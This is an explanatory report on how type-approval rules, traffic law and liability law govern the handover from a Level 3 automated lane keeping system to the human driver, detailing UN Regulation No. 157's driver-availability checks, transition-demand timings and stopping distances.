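# Legal and regulatory design of human takeover in conditional automation

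## Conditional automation and the three kinds of law that govern it

In conditional automation, a system does all the driving in set conditions while a person in the driver's seat stays ready to take over when asked. Engineers call it Level 3, from the scale maintained by SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. The main international rules for it, UN Regulation No. 157 (R157), cover automated lane keeping systems (ALKS), which drive a car along a motorway for long periods without driver input.

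Suppose a driver in slow motorway traffic has switched on an ALKS and is watching a film on the car's central display. Roadworks ahead have removed the lane markings. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) lists road construction and missing lane markings as "unplanned events", meaning events that are very likely to happen but whose location nobody knows in advance. The system issues a transition demand, which is a request for the driver to take over. The film stops at the same moment, because R157 requires the car to suspend any display that the driver is using for something other than driving. The driver looks up, takes the wheel and steers past the cones. If the driver had not responded, the car would have begun a minimum risk manoeuvre, an automatic stop.

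Type approval, the official certification of a vehicle model before it goes on sale, determines whether the manufacturer may sell a car that behaves like this. Traffic law determines whether the driver may watch the film and what the driver must do when it stops. If the car had hit a road worker, the law of criminal and civil liability would have determined who deserved punishment and who had to pay. Different bodies write these rules, and the rules may not be consistent with each other.

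### Who must notice, and who must act

The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating and responding to traffic. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2018), in a guide it has since updated, quotes SAE's definition, which covers every "operational and tactical" function that driving requires in real time and excludes strategic decisions such as where to go. R157 defines the task more narrowly, as the control and execution of all the vehicle's lengthwise and sideways movements. Read alone, that definition would leave out watching the road, but this matters little in practice because R157 separately requires an active system to manage all situations, including failures.

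The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is meant to drive. R157 limits ALKS to roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The original text capped the speed at 60 km/h, but the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. Within that cap, the system must set its own lower speed limit according to the weather and the state of its sensors, so the usable domain can shrink while the car is moving.

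SAE's levels are easiest to tell apart by asking who must notice that something is wrong and who must then act. The short descriptions in the new September 2026 edition of SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* give these answers, though SAE cautions that they are not the formal definitions.

| Level | Who must notice | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, who supervises all the time | The driver |
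| 3 | The system, which alerts the person; the person must also notice an evident vehicle malfunction | The person, after the alert or malfunction |
| 4 | The system | The system; no human has to drive to reduce the risk |

Level 3 differs from Level 2 because the driver may disengage, not because the car can stop itself. *UN Regulation No 171*, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024), covers Level 2 driver assistance and also requires the car to warn an inattentive driver and eventually stop if the driver does not respond. The Level 2 driver must still watch the road and the system throughout, and remains responsible. Under the regulation, only an automated driving system, meaning Level 3 and above, may let the driver disengage, because only such a system can by definition handle every situation reasonably expected in its design domain without the driver's input.

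The line between Levels 3 and 4 is harder to draw. *Bringing autonomous driving into the realm of practice*, the German Federal Government's questions and answers for the public, describes a Level 4 system as one that asks the driver to take over and brings the car to a low-risk state if the driver does not. An ALKS does the same, although it is Level 3. SAE's wording gives a better test: whether the design relies on a human to drive. R157 does rely on one, since the stop is meant for a driver who should have responded and did not, or for a severe failure.

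SAE assigns a level to the feature in use at a given moment, not to the car. The same car may be at Level 2 on a country road and at Level 3 on the motorway ten minutes later, and the person's job changes with the level. The level describes the role that the design gives the person, regardless of what the person does. A driver who stops watching the road at Level 2 is neglecting the task but is still the driver, and the feature is still Level 2.

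### Type approval

R157 is one of the vehicle regulations under a UN agreement of 1958 (the 1958 Agreement). A manufacturer applies for approval of a vehicle type and submits a description of the system, along with a representative vehicle for a technical service to test. If the type meets the requirements, the authority must grant approval, and other countries that apply the regulation recognise that approval. A new regulation binds every party to the 1958 Agreement that does not notify its disagreement. The treaty record of the United Nations (2020) shows 57 parties applying R157, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China.

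This kind of law can govern much of the handover, including what the car must detect, how it must warn, how long it must keep driving and how it must stop. It can also extend to traffic law, since R157 requires an active system to obey the traffic rules of the country it is driving in. However, its duties fall on the manufacturer and the car, and its penalties apply to production that departs from the approved type. R157's rules on displays are "without prejudice to driver behaviour rules" in each country, so the fact that an approved car can play a film does not show that the driver may watch it.

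UN Regulation No. 171 has a similar limit. It requires manufacturers to supply educational material, but its drafters acknowledged that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers read or understand it.

Type approval has recently moved beyond motorway lane keeping. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in general, including cars without driver controls. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and that manufacturers must run audited safety management and keep monitoring their vehicles after sale. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, whereas The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027. The later date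 matches the timing of R157, which the forum adopted in June 2020 and which took effect the following January.

### Rules on driver conduct

Traffic law governs the person's conduct, and much of it derives from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic of 1968. The United Nations' treaty record, *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), lists 91 parties. Four of the Convention's duties bear on automation, and all four remain in the consolidated text maintained by the Dutch government, Overheid.nl's *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968). Every moving vehicle must have a driver (Article 8(1)). The driver must be able to control it at all times (Article 8(5)) and must have it under control in all circumstances, so as to exercise due care (Article 13(1)). The driver must also at all times "minimize any activity other than driving" (Article 8(6)). The parties must make their own rules of the road conform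 to the Convention in substance, but it sets no penalties and leaves those to them.

A driver who supervises a Level 2 system can meet all of these duties, but one who watches a film at Level 3 has trouble meeting them. In January 2012 a project group at BASt, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, published what it believed to be the first legal assessment of the question in Germany, *Rechtsfolgen zunehmender Fahrzeugautomatisierung* ("Legal consequences of increasing vehicle automation"; Gasser, Arzt and colleagues, 2012). The report distinguished partial, high and full automation; high automation corresponds roughly to today's Level 3. The group acknowledged that its conclusions were hypothetical because it worked from invented descriptions of systems.

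They found partial automation lawful because the driver keeps watching the traffic and can step in at any moment. They found high and full automation incompatible with the German Road Traffic Code because a driver who relied on the system completely would breach the duties of attention and control. A driver could have complied by watching the road the whole time, but the system would then have been of little use.

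Germany proposed at the UN that the Convention be revised, arguing that newer assistance systems conflicted with the rule that drivers must always be in control, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Consistency between the Convention on Road Traffic (1968) and Vehicle Technical Regulations* (2013). Belgium, France, Italy and Austria joined Germany in a formal amendment, which Overheid.nl's *Verdrag inzake het wegverkeer* reproduces. It added Article 8(5bis), due to take effect on 23 March 2016 according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Economic Commission for Europe and automated vehicles* (2015). The article treats a vehicle system as compatible with the two duties of control if it meets international vehicle regulations or, failing that, if the driver can override it or switch it off. An ALKS meets the first condition and would also meet the second. But the amendment did not change the requirement for a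 driver or the duty to minimise other activities.

A second amendment, Article 34bis, addressed the requirement that a vehicle have a driver. Eight governments, including France, Sweden and the Russian Federation, proposed it in UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020). The article treats the requirement as met while the vehicle is using an automated driving system that complies with both the technical rules and domestic legislation on how people may operate the system. It took effect on 14 July 2022, according to Overheid.nl's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* (2021).

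Its effect stops at the border. According to the governments' explanatory memorandum, no country has to accept automated driving on its roads merely because another country allows it. Type approval, by contrast, remains valid when a car crosses from one R157 country into another, so the driver still has an approved vehicle but may lose the right to look away from the road.

Governments have disagreed about how much of this was necessary. In the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1* (2021), the British government called Article 34bis "merely clarificatory" and held that the Convention was already flexible enough. That is plausible for the duty to be able to control the car, which a person sitting at a working steering wheel arguably meets. It is harder to reconcile with Article 8(6), which requires a driver to minimise other activities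 "at all times". Article 34bis does not specify whether the person at Level 3 is still a driver for that purpose, or what that person may do, so national law has to settle both questions. A UN expert group is drafting a separate instrument on the use of automated vehicles in traffic and was still meeting in December 2025, according to the timetable of the United Nations' *Group of Experts on Drafting a New Legal Instrument* (2025).

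### Criminal and civil liability

Liability law applies after something has gone wrong. Criminal law determines whether someone's conduct deserves punishment, while civil law determines who bears the loss and can make a person pay even if they did nothing blameworthy. The prospect of paying may persuade a manufacturer to build a car that warns its driver sooner, but neither kind of law can directly make the car do so.

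Gasser and colleagues' analysis of civil liability in Germany shows how far it depends on the rules of conduct. German law holds the keeper of a vehicle, usually its owner, liable for damage, and they expected this to stay the same at every degree of automation. The law also presumes that the driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. They argued that this presumption may no longer be fair once traffic law allows drivers to turn to other things. The change could be larger still for the manufacturer, which at the higher degrees of automation could face product liability for any damage not caused by a third party's misconduct or by the driver overriding the system.

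Glancing at a film may be negligent under one traffic code and permitted under another, and who is liable may differ as a result. Type approval does not resolve this, because it certifies a vehicle model and cannot establish what happened in a particular car at a particular time. It does supply evidence, however, because R157 requires a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which makes it possible to determine how the system and the driver interacted.

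### From the 2012 report to the 2024 Act

The rules arrived piecemeal over twelve years.

| Date | Step | Kind of law |
|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | The BASt group finds high automation incompatible with the German driver's duties | Conduct, liability |
| March 2016 | Article 8(5bis) of the Vienna Convention takes effect | Conduct |
| June 2017 | Germany permits highly automated driving with a driver on board | Conduct, liability |
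| January 2021 | R157 enters into force | Type approval |
| July 2021 | Germany permits driverless vehicles in approved areas | Approval, conduct, liability |
| January 2022 | The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission recommend a new legal framework | All three |
| July 2022 | Article 34bis of the Vienna Convention takes effect | Conduct |
| May 2024 | Britain's Automated Vehicles Act becomes law and creates the user-in-charge, a person who is in position to control the car but is not controlling it | All three |

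Germany and Britain regulated the driver and the vehicle in opposite orders. Germany set legal duties for the driver three and a half years before R157 created an international route for approving automated lane keeping systems. Britain applied R157 from the day it took effect and passed its own statute on the person in the driver's seat more than three years later.

Germany's Act on Automated Driving of 2017 and Act on Autonomous Driving of 2021 are easy to confuse because they have similar names and both amend the Road Traffic Act. The 2017 law requires drivers to take over when the car prompts them, so it is the starting point for working out what someone watching a film on the motorway owes other road users. The German Federal Government explains that this law lets a vehicle take over the driving in certain circumstances, "but there must always be a driver". The 2021 law covers vehicles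 that need no driver, in operating areas approved by the authorities of the federal states. It provides for a technical supervisor, a person outside the vehicle who can deactivate it or authorise a manoeuvre.

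## How the car checks that the driver can take over

An ALKS relies on a human to take over, so the car has to confirm that someone can. R157 requires a check before the system starts driving and further checks for as long as it drives.

### Switching the system on

The system is off whenever the driver starts the car, and only a deliberate action by the driver can activate it. The United Nations text of R157 allows activation only if all of these conditions hold:

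- The driver is in the seat and wearing the belt.
- The driver is available to take over.
- No failure affects the system's operation or safety.
- The DSSAD, which records who was driving, is working.
- The surroundings and the road allow the system to operate.
- The system has passed its self-check.
- The car is on the kind of road to which R157 limits ALKS.

If one of these conditions is no longer met, as can happen when lane markings are missing at roadworks, the car must issue a transition demand immediately, unless R157 provides otherwise.

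Under R157, the car must issue a transition demand when the driver has been out of the seat for more than one second or unbuckles the belt. Availability is harder to establish than presence, since a driver can be belted in the seat but asleep. If the driver seems unavailable, the car gives a warning before it issues the demand.

### Checking that the driver is available

The system must treat the driver as unavailable unless the driver has met at least two separate criteria for availability within the last 30 seconds. R157's examples are input to a control that only the driver uses, eye blinking, eye closure, and conscious movement of the head or body. The manufacturer chooses the criteria and must justify their number and combination with documented evidence. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Audi's "driver availability detection" used a camera in the upper part of the instrument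 panel to analyse blinking and the position and motion of the head.

Deans, Guy and colleagues (2025), in *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods*, a report for Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, read this as a requirement for positive confirmation. The car must find evidence that the driver is awake and responsive, rather than detect that the driver is asleep, and if it finds none it must assume the driver is not awake and responsive. If sensors fail, for example because low sun blinds the camera, and the car can monitor fewer than two criteria, it must respond as it would to a sleeping driver.

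That response starts with a "distinctive warning", and R157 lets the manufacturer choose its form. The warning continues until the driver takes appropriate action or a transition demand begins. The car must issue the demand once the warning has lasted 15 seconds.

### Why R157 also tests for attention

A driver watching a film counts as available, because they blink and shift in the seat, but not as attentive. R157 counts a driver as attentive if the system confirms at least one of the following: the driver is looking mainly at the road ahead, the driver is looking at the rear-view mirrors, or the driver's head movements are mainly directed towards the driving task.

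The rule needs tests of both availability and attentiveness because they apply at different moments. Requiring attention the whole time would turn the driver back into a Level 2 supervisor. But availability is too low a standard for the moment of takeover, because a driver who grabs the wheel while still reading a phone is available but has not looked at the road. So taking hold of the wheel in response to a transition demand switches the system off only if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive. Attentiveness also affects how firmly a driver must steer to override the system.

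The attention test is still modest. A driver can pass it by looking at a mirror, and gaze direction cannot show whether the driver has understood the surrounding traffic.

### Why built-in screens must shut off

The car must stop the film when a transition demand begins or the system switches off, whichever comes first. R157's introduction lists this among its measures against misunderstanding and misuse. Stopping the film removes a distraction just when the driver should look back at the road, and the abrupt stop probably also alerts the driver. Huysamen, Collins and Wardle (2021), in *General Safety Regulation*, a study for the European Commission, found that tasks involving the eyes, or the eyes and hands together, lengthen a driver's reaction to a takeover request, and recommended the same shut-off.

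The rule has two gaps. It covers only the car's own displays, so it does not stop the driver from using a phone or reading a paperback. National traffic law determines whether the driver may use either. The rule also takes effect only at the transition demand, not at the earlier availability warning. If a driver stops responding during a film, R157 allows the film to keep playing for up to 15 seconds while the warning runs, although a manufacturer could choose to pause it sooner.

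### A driver who falls asleep

Suppose the driver falls asleep just after both criteria have confirmed availability. The car may rely on that confirmation for 30 seconds. It must then warn the driver, and it may go on warning for 15 seconds before it issues a transition demand. An ordinary minimum risk manoeuvre cannot begin until at least ten seconds after that. Adding these up gives 30 + 15 + 10 = 55 seconds. At a constant speed, the car covers the following distances:

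| Time since the last confirmation | What R157 requires or allows | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | The warning must begin | 500 m | 1.1 km |
| 45 seconds | The transition demand must begin | 750 m | 1.6 km |
| 55 seconds | The fallback stop may begin | 920 m | 2.0 km |

This calculation follows from the regulation's limits and does not describe any particular car. A manufacturer may be stricter, because R157 lets the system treat the driver as unavailable at any time, and the car may also slow down once the demand has begun. The total could also be longer, because the 30 and 15 seconds are upper limits but the ten seconds is a minimum, so a manufacturer could start the stop later. The full 30 seconds are available only if both criteria confirmed the driver's availability at the last moment. If one had last done so 20 seconds earlier, the warning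 would have to start after ten seconds. By comparison, a driver who climbs out of the seat could trigger a fallback stop after about 11 seconds, or roughly 400 m at 130 km/h.

During the 55-second delay, the system is still driving and must manage every situation. If it meets roadworks 20 seconds after the driver falls asleep, it must issue a transition demand as soon as it detects them, and the stop can begin ten seconds later, so the slow availability check adds no danger. The delay matters more after a severe failure. Under R157, the system may then no longer be able to meet its requirements, but it should aim to return control safely to the driver. That may not be possible if the driver has been asleep for half a minute.

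The calculation also assumes that the sensors read the sleeping driver correctly. If the system mistakes a nodding head for conscious movement and a flickering eyelid for a blink, the 30 seconds start again and can keep restarting as long as the mistake continues.

### How well monitoring works

Sleepiness is a predictable result of this kind of driving. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026) reports an experiment on takeover reminders that use smell and sound. Participants went through 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving because earlier research had linked long periods of low engagement to sleepiness and reduced readiness. They had no film or game, which limits what the experiment can show about drivers who do. Huysamen and colleagues thought that such tasks might keep drivers more alert. They also noted that a camera can monitor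 drowsiness continuously only while it can see the driver's eyes, which may rule out some of the activities that would help the driver stay awake.

*Driver state detection and recognition in conditional automated driving* (Wu, Nartey and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent survey of detection methods. It covers 85 studies, most from 2021 to 2025, and only 12 dealt directly with Level 3. Another 49 used substitute tasks that approximate the demands of driving, and 20 were controlled laboratory or simulator studies of vigilance.

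Camera systems often scored above 90% in controlled tests, and one that analysed video for signs of drowsiness reached 95.3%. Scores fell when the light changed, when drivers turned their heads or when something covered part of the face, all of which are routine in a car. An infrared system that estimated where drivers were looking scored between 73.1% and 83.1%, depending on the time of day and whether they wore glasses. This result is more relevant to R157's attention test than to its availability test. The reviewers found the same pattern with ordinary, infrared and thermal cameras, and suggested that camera-based sensing itself, rather than particular hardware, causes the weakness.

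R157's two criteria are safer than one if they fail independently, but a single camera can measure both blinking and eye closure, and sunglasses can interfere with both measurements. If the system detects that it can no longer track the driver's eyes, it must warn the driver, so this kind of failure is fairly safe. The failure is dangerous when the system misreads the eyes and doesn't detect the error.

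Accuracy scores are also a poor guide to how often that happens. If a driver is asleep for one minute in every hundred, a detector that always reports "awake" is 99% accurate. Sensitivity, the share of sleeping drivers that the detector catches, is more useful, but Wu and colleagues found that the reported measures varied between studies. Many studies also left unclear whether their systems worked in real time.

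Sensors that measure the body directly may catch what a camera misses. *When Context Dominates* (2026) notes that physiological signals can reveal changes in a driver's readiness while visible behaviour stays the same. But reported accuracy varies widely. In Wu and colleagues' review, one simulator study that combined brain, muscle, pulse, breathing and skin measurements reported 98.63%, while a system that used brain, heart and skin signals reached 82% on people whose data it had not been trained on. Few car buyers are likely to accept electrodes, but a less intrusive system that combined heat and seat-pressure sensors predicted drowsiness with 83% accuracy on a real highway.

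Training data are another weak point. Some researchers make participants drowsy with a long, boring drive, and others deprive them of sleep. *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* (2025) warns that a detector trained on one kind of drowsiness may struggle with another. Han and Yoon, of South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, recorded the eye movements of 100 people during simulated Level 3 driving, which is close to the situation R157 regulates, but they measured drowsiness only every five minutes, using the nine-point Karolinska Sleepiness Scale. Ratings that far apart can show whether a detector tracks a gradual decline in alertness, but not whether it would detect within 30 seconds that someone had fallen asleep.

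There is less evidence on detecting sudden illness. The camera studies in Wu and colleagues' review covered distraction, drowsiness, emotion and gaze. A driver who faints and slumps with closed eyes would probably fail the same criteria as a sleeping driver, but a conscious driver who is too ill to drive might keep blinking and moving, and so count as available.

The technology seems to be improving, but nobody has shown that it is reliable enough for this job. In 2021 Huysamen and colleagues concluded that technical limits prevented continuous and reliable monitoring of drowsiness. Four years later, industry sources interviewed by Deans and colleagues said that cameras had improved greatly in the previous two or three years, but it was still hard to make them work for every driver. Some of those sources supply the systems, so they may overstate the progress.

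To get approval under R157, the manufacturer must satisfy the technical service that the car can detect an available driver, but Deans and colleagues found no specific performance test in the regulation, and its availability rule sets no threshold for drowsiness. The European Union's separate rule on drowsiness warnings requires a warning at level 8 on the Karolinska scale ("sleepy, some effort to keep awake") and a validation study with at least ten participants. A driver at level 8 is still blinking and moving, and could pass an R157 check that relied on those signs alone. The drowsiness rule cannot simply be extended to Level 3, because many of the systems built for it detect drowsiness from changes in steering, and at Level 3 the driver is not steering.

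### Amendments up to 2026

Regulators have not tightened the check in R157 itself. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) summarizes the first four supplements to the version in force since January 2023, which dealt with matters such as lane changes, data recording and electromagnetic interference. The fourth also revised the terminology for the system's status after the engine starts, which is part of R157's activation rules. The main proposals for a sixth supplement concern reporting critical incidents, and a seventh, due for a vote in March 2027, covers safety management and cars that operate in several countries. None of these summaries mentions a change to the list of conditions for activation or to the tests of the driver's availability and attentiveness.

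The proposed fifth supplement could matter more, because under it R157 would not apply to an ALKS already approved under UN Regulation No. 185 (R185), the new general regulation on automated driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists the proposal for a vote in June 2026. The October 2024 draft of R185 that Deans and colleagues examined required the car to assess continuously whether the user was available and in a position to drive, but had no equivalent of the two criteria or the 30 seconds.

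R185 may also lack an express rule on screens. In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed adding one, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The rule would suspend any activity that the car provides only because the system is driving, such as a film, but not music or navigation. They also want a stricter test of whether the driver is ready to take control. Besides having looked in the right places, the driver would have to be physically able to operate the controls and have responded appropriately to the handover.

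## How the car asks the driver to take over and gives back control

An available driver may still be watching a film when the system meets something it cannot handle. R157 therefore specifies what must trigger a transition demand, how the warning must escalate and what the driver has to do before the system switches off.

### What triggers a transition demand

The system must recognise every situation in which it needs to return control, and when applying for approval, the manufacturer must declare the types of situation. A "planned event" is a situation known in advance, such as a motorway exit that is already on the driver's route when the system is activated. The system must demand a takeover early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver never responds.

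For unplanned events, the United Nations text requires only that the takeover demand start as soon as the system detects them. Its examples include roadworks, missing lane markings, bad weather, an approaching emergency vehicle and a load falling from a truck. How much road the driver has left therefore depends on how far ahead the sensors can detect the problem.

A failure that prevents the system from meeting R157's requirements also triggers a demand immediately. Unless the failure is severe, the system must still drive safely during the demand, so the manufacturer has to build in enough redundancy for the car to drive for at least ten seconds with, for example, a failed sensor. A broken data recorder (DSSAD) also triggers a demand, because a working recorder is one of the conditions for activation.

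The driver also triggers a demand by leaving the seat, unbuckling the belt, remaining unavailable after a warning, pressing the brake or accelerator, or switching on the indicator. The pedal or indicator input must exceed a "reasonable threshold", so that a light accidental touch has no effect. R157 does not explain why the indicator counts, but presumably a driver who signals a lane change intends to steer.

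Under the 2021 UN text, the car had to stop after any detectable collision. Under the current version, if a competent and careful driver would have noticed the collision, the car must respond as national traffic rules prescribe and issue a transition demand unless one is already active.

Once a demand has begun, it ends only when the system switches off or the minimum risk manoeuvre starts. For example, if a driver unbuckles the belt to take off a coat, a demand starts, and buckling up again does not end it. The driver has to take over, and can then reactivate the system if the conditions for doing so are met.

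### From the first warning to the fallback stop

A constant light near the driver's line of sight, such as a strip on the steering wheel rim, shows that the system is driving. When a takeover demand begins, the light must change, for example by turning another colour or flashing slowly. The warning then develops as follows.

| Time since the demand began | What the driver sees, hears or feels | What the car does |
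|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A visual signal, plus a sound, a signal the driver can feel, or both | Keeps driving and suspends its own films and games |
| 4 seconds at the latest | A stronger warning, which must include a signal the driver can feel unless the car is stationary | Keeps driving |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | A further change to show urgency, such as a flashing red steering wheel on the display | Starts the minimum risk manoeuvre |

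The display must show hands on a steering wheel, so that the driver can understand the instruction without reading. The physical ("haptic") signal may be constant or intermittent, and a short jolt of braking can provide it. This signal is useful for a driver wearing headphones and looking down at a book, who could miss both the light and the sound. If an unfastened seat belt caused the takeover demand, the car may use the second stage of its ordinary seat-belt reminder instead of the demand's own sound.

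The system keeps driving throughout the transition phase. It may slow down for safety, but it must not stop the car unless the situation requires it, as when an obstacle blocks the lane. Below 20 km/h, however, a braking jolt meant as a warning may bring the car to a halt. If the car does stop, its hazard lights must come on within five seconds. The system must also operate the wipers, demister and lights whenever the driver needs them to resume driving. A car that can change lanes by itself should avoid starting a lane change if it predicts that a takeover demand will occur during the change.

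R157 allows an ordinary fallback stop to begin no earlier than ten seconds after the takeover demand, but this does not guarantee the driver ten seconds to prepare. It separately requires the demand to leave "sufficient time" for a safe transition, without saying how many seconds are sufficient. The transition phase may also be much shorter than ten seconds, because a driver who takes the wheel after one second and looks at the road gets control immediately, even if they have not yet worked out what the traffic is doing. A driver who has not taken over by the end of the ten seconds may still not be ready.

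Manufacturers may describe a shorter response time to drivers. BMW Group's *Road to autonomous driving*, which presents the company's Level 3 system for the 7 Series, tells customers that they must always be prepared to resume control "within a few seconds" of a prompt, for example at roadworks. This is compatible with R157 because BMW is describing how ready it expects the driver to be, while R157 limits how soon the car may begin to stop.

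GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of the supplements adopted up to 2025 mention no change to these times.

### What counts as taking over

Overriding the system is different from switching it off. In an override, the driver's input takes priority over the system's control of steering or speed, but the system remains active. For example, a driver who brakes with both hands off the wheel slows the car without taking over. The system keeps steering and issues a transition demand.

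These are the main combinations under R157:

| What the driver does | Result |
|---|---|
| Brakes harder than the system, without holding the wheel | The car slows, the system keeps steering and a demand begins |
| Switches on the indicator | A demand begins |
| Holds the wheel and overrides the system by braking or accelerating | The system switches off |
| Holds the wheel and steers beyond the set threshold | The system switches off |
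| Takes hold of the wheel during a demand, while attentive | The system switches off |
| Takes hold of the wheel during a demand, while still looking at a phone | The system stays on and the demand continues |
| Uses the off switch while in control of the steering | The system switches off |

The off switch must resist accidental use, for instance by requiring a long press, a double press or two presses at once. The manufacturer must also ensure that the driver controls the steering when switching the system off, either by putting the switch on the steering wheel or by having the car check that the driver is holding the wheel. Similarly, the steering threshold combines a force with a duration, so a brief knock from an elbow should not count as taking over.

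Merely touching the wheel is not enough to switch the system off, because a driver may touch it by reflex when an alarm sounds. If the system switched off then, nobody would be steering deliberately.

R157 applies the attention test when the driver takes hold of the wheel, and the test also affects the steering threshold, but the regulation sets no attention condition when the driver brakes while holding the wheel. A startled driver could therefore grip the wheel, brake hard and receive control without having looked up.

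A good reason to accept that risk is that the driver may be braking for something the sensors have missed. A car that ignored the brake pedal until it had checked the driver's gaze could cause the crash the driver was trying to prevent. But R157 allows the system to reduce or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input has created an imminent risk of collision, such as a sudden swerve towards a car in the next lane. This is an exception to the statement in R157's introduction that the driver can override the system "at any time".

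The car must also signal to the driver that the system has switched off, but this signal can be slight. The car must remove the "active" symbol or the instruction to take over from the display. It must also make a sound, unless the driver switched the system off after a demand that already included one. In many ordinary handovers, then, the only required confirmation that the human is now driving is that the symbol or instruction disappears. Drivers will usually know they are in control because they have just taken the wheel, but a driver who is unsure has to notice that something is missing from the display.

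### Why the car may not step down to driver assistance

After an ALKS switches off, the car may not automatically start any other function that continuously steers it or controls its speed. For example, it may not automatically switch to Level 2 assistance that keeps the car centred in its lane while the driver supervises.

R157 gives no specific reason, but the ban fits its general aim of preventing misunderstanding. If lane-centring assistance started automatically when a driver took the wheel at the roadworks, the car would hold its lane just as it did a minute earlier. The driver might conclude that it was driving itself again and go back to a phone, even though at Level 2 the driver has to notice the next hazard. Without the assistance, the car would soon begin to drift, and the driver would feel it.

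The rule makes the car withdraw most of its help when the driver may be least prepared to do without it. To reduce this problem, R157 allows a corrective steering function to remain active after the handover and gradually fade, so that the driver gets used to steering again. It also requires safety systems that intervene when a collision is imminent, including automatic emergency braking and stability control, to stay on. The ban covers only automatic transitions, so the driver may still choose to switch on lane-centring assistance.

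The issue arises because manufacturers have sold both levels in one car. BMW Group presented the combination of its assistance systems with Level 3 in the 7 Series as a significant advance. Such cars have since become rarer. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026), citing the German trade paper Automobilwoche, reported that BMW planned to drop its Level 3 system, which worked at up to 60 km/h, when it updated the 7 Series in late April 2026. The company intended to concentrate on advanced Level 2 assistance instead. BMW and Mercedes-Benz had both apparently concluded that Level 3 technology was expensive and usable in too few situations.

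Governments have also reconsidered the ban for newer systems. On 3 December 2025, while the general rules on automated driving were being drafted, Germany and the United Kingdom proposed letting a system fall back to assisted driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. A driver who has just looked up would then still have help with the steering, but the car would have to make it unmistakable that the driver must supervise. R157 avoids this problem by removing the assistance.

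Those general rules, R185, are still a draft. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, R185 will count as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the 1958 Agreement object. It would take effect the same day, probably 30 January 2027. GlobalAutoRegs describes a proposal to exempt systems approved under R185 from R157. That exemption would cover the ban on stepping down.

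### How early the demand must come before an exit

R157's times determine how far before a planned event the system must ask the driver to take over. Suppose a car is travelling at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s) and the driver's route leaves the motorway at the next exit. The system must allow for a driver who never responds, so it needs enough road for a transition phase of at least ten seconds and then for the car to stop. In an ordinary minimum risk manoeuvre, the system should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s².

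If *v* is the speed in metres per second, the car covers 10*v* metres during the transition phase and *v*²/(2 × 4) metres while braking. At 130 km/h this gives 361 m plus 163 m, or 524 m in total. The whole sequence takes about 19 seconds. The same calculation at other speeds gives these rounded results, shown beside the distance at which R157 requires the sensors to be able to recognise a target ahead:

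| Speed | Ten-second transition phase | Stop at 4 m/s² | Total distance | Minimum forward detection range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 46 m |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m | 90 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 150 m |

The totals assume that the car holds its speed for exactly ten seconds and then brakes as hard as the ordinary limit allows. The car needs less distance if it slows down during the transition phase, and more if it brakes more gently. At 2 m/s², the total at 130 km/h rises to 687 m. Moving to the hard shoulder before stopping may also add distance.

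At every speed in the table, the car has to issue the demand while the exit is still well beyond the range that R157 requires of the forward sensors. A car with only that minimum range would detect the exit too late, so it would have to get the exit's location from a map or the planned route. This is why the definition of a planned event includes advance knowledge.

Unmapped roadworks are harder to handle because the takeover demand starts only when the sensors recognise them. If that happens 150 m ahead at 130 km/h, a car holding its speed would reach the roadworks after 4.2 seconds and be 211 m past their start when the ten seconds ran out. R157 still requires the system to keep operating. The system must therefore either slow down sharply or be able to drive through the roadworks for several seconds, so a manufacturer cannot design it to simply stop working at the edge of its operational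 design domain.

### Why the system must handle emergencies itself

Suppose a stationary car blocks the lane 150 m ahead. If the system detected it at that distance and immediately issued a transition demand, a driver travelling at 130 km/h would have 4.2 seconds before impact. The stronger warning is not due until four seconds after the demand, when the car would be about 6 m from the obstacle. A driver might react sooner, but R157 does not rely on this. It requires the system to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle, a stationary road user or a blocked lane at any speed at which it may operate.

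The minimum detection range follows from this requirement. R157 bases its table of ranges on braking at 5 m/s², at which a car travelling at 130 km/h needs 130 m to stop. The required range at that speed is 150 m, which leaves 20 m, or a little over half a second, for the system to react. The system therefore has to lower its speed limit on a slippery road or in fog, when the car may be unable to brake that hard or detect objects that far ahead.

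If the system reacts at once, it can stop within the 150 m by braking at about 4.3 m/s². R157 does not class this as an emergency, because it defines an imminent collision risk as one that the car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s², and it treats any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. In this example, the car would need to brake at 5 m/s² if it waited until the obstacle was 130 m away. In either case it would stop about eight seconds after detection, before an ordinary fallback stop could have begun.

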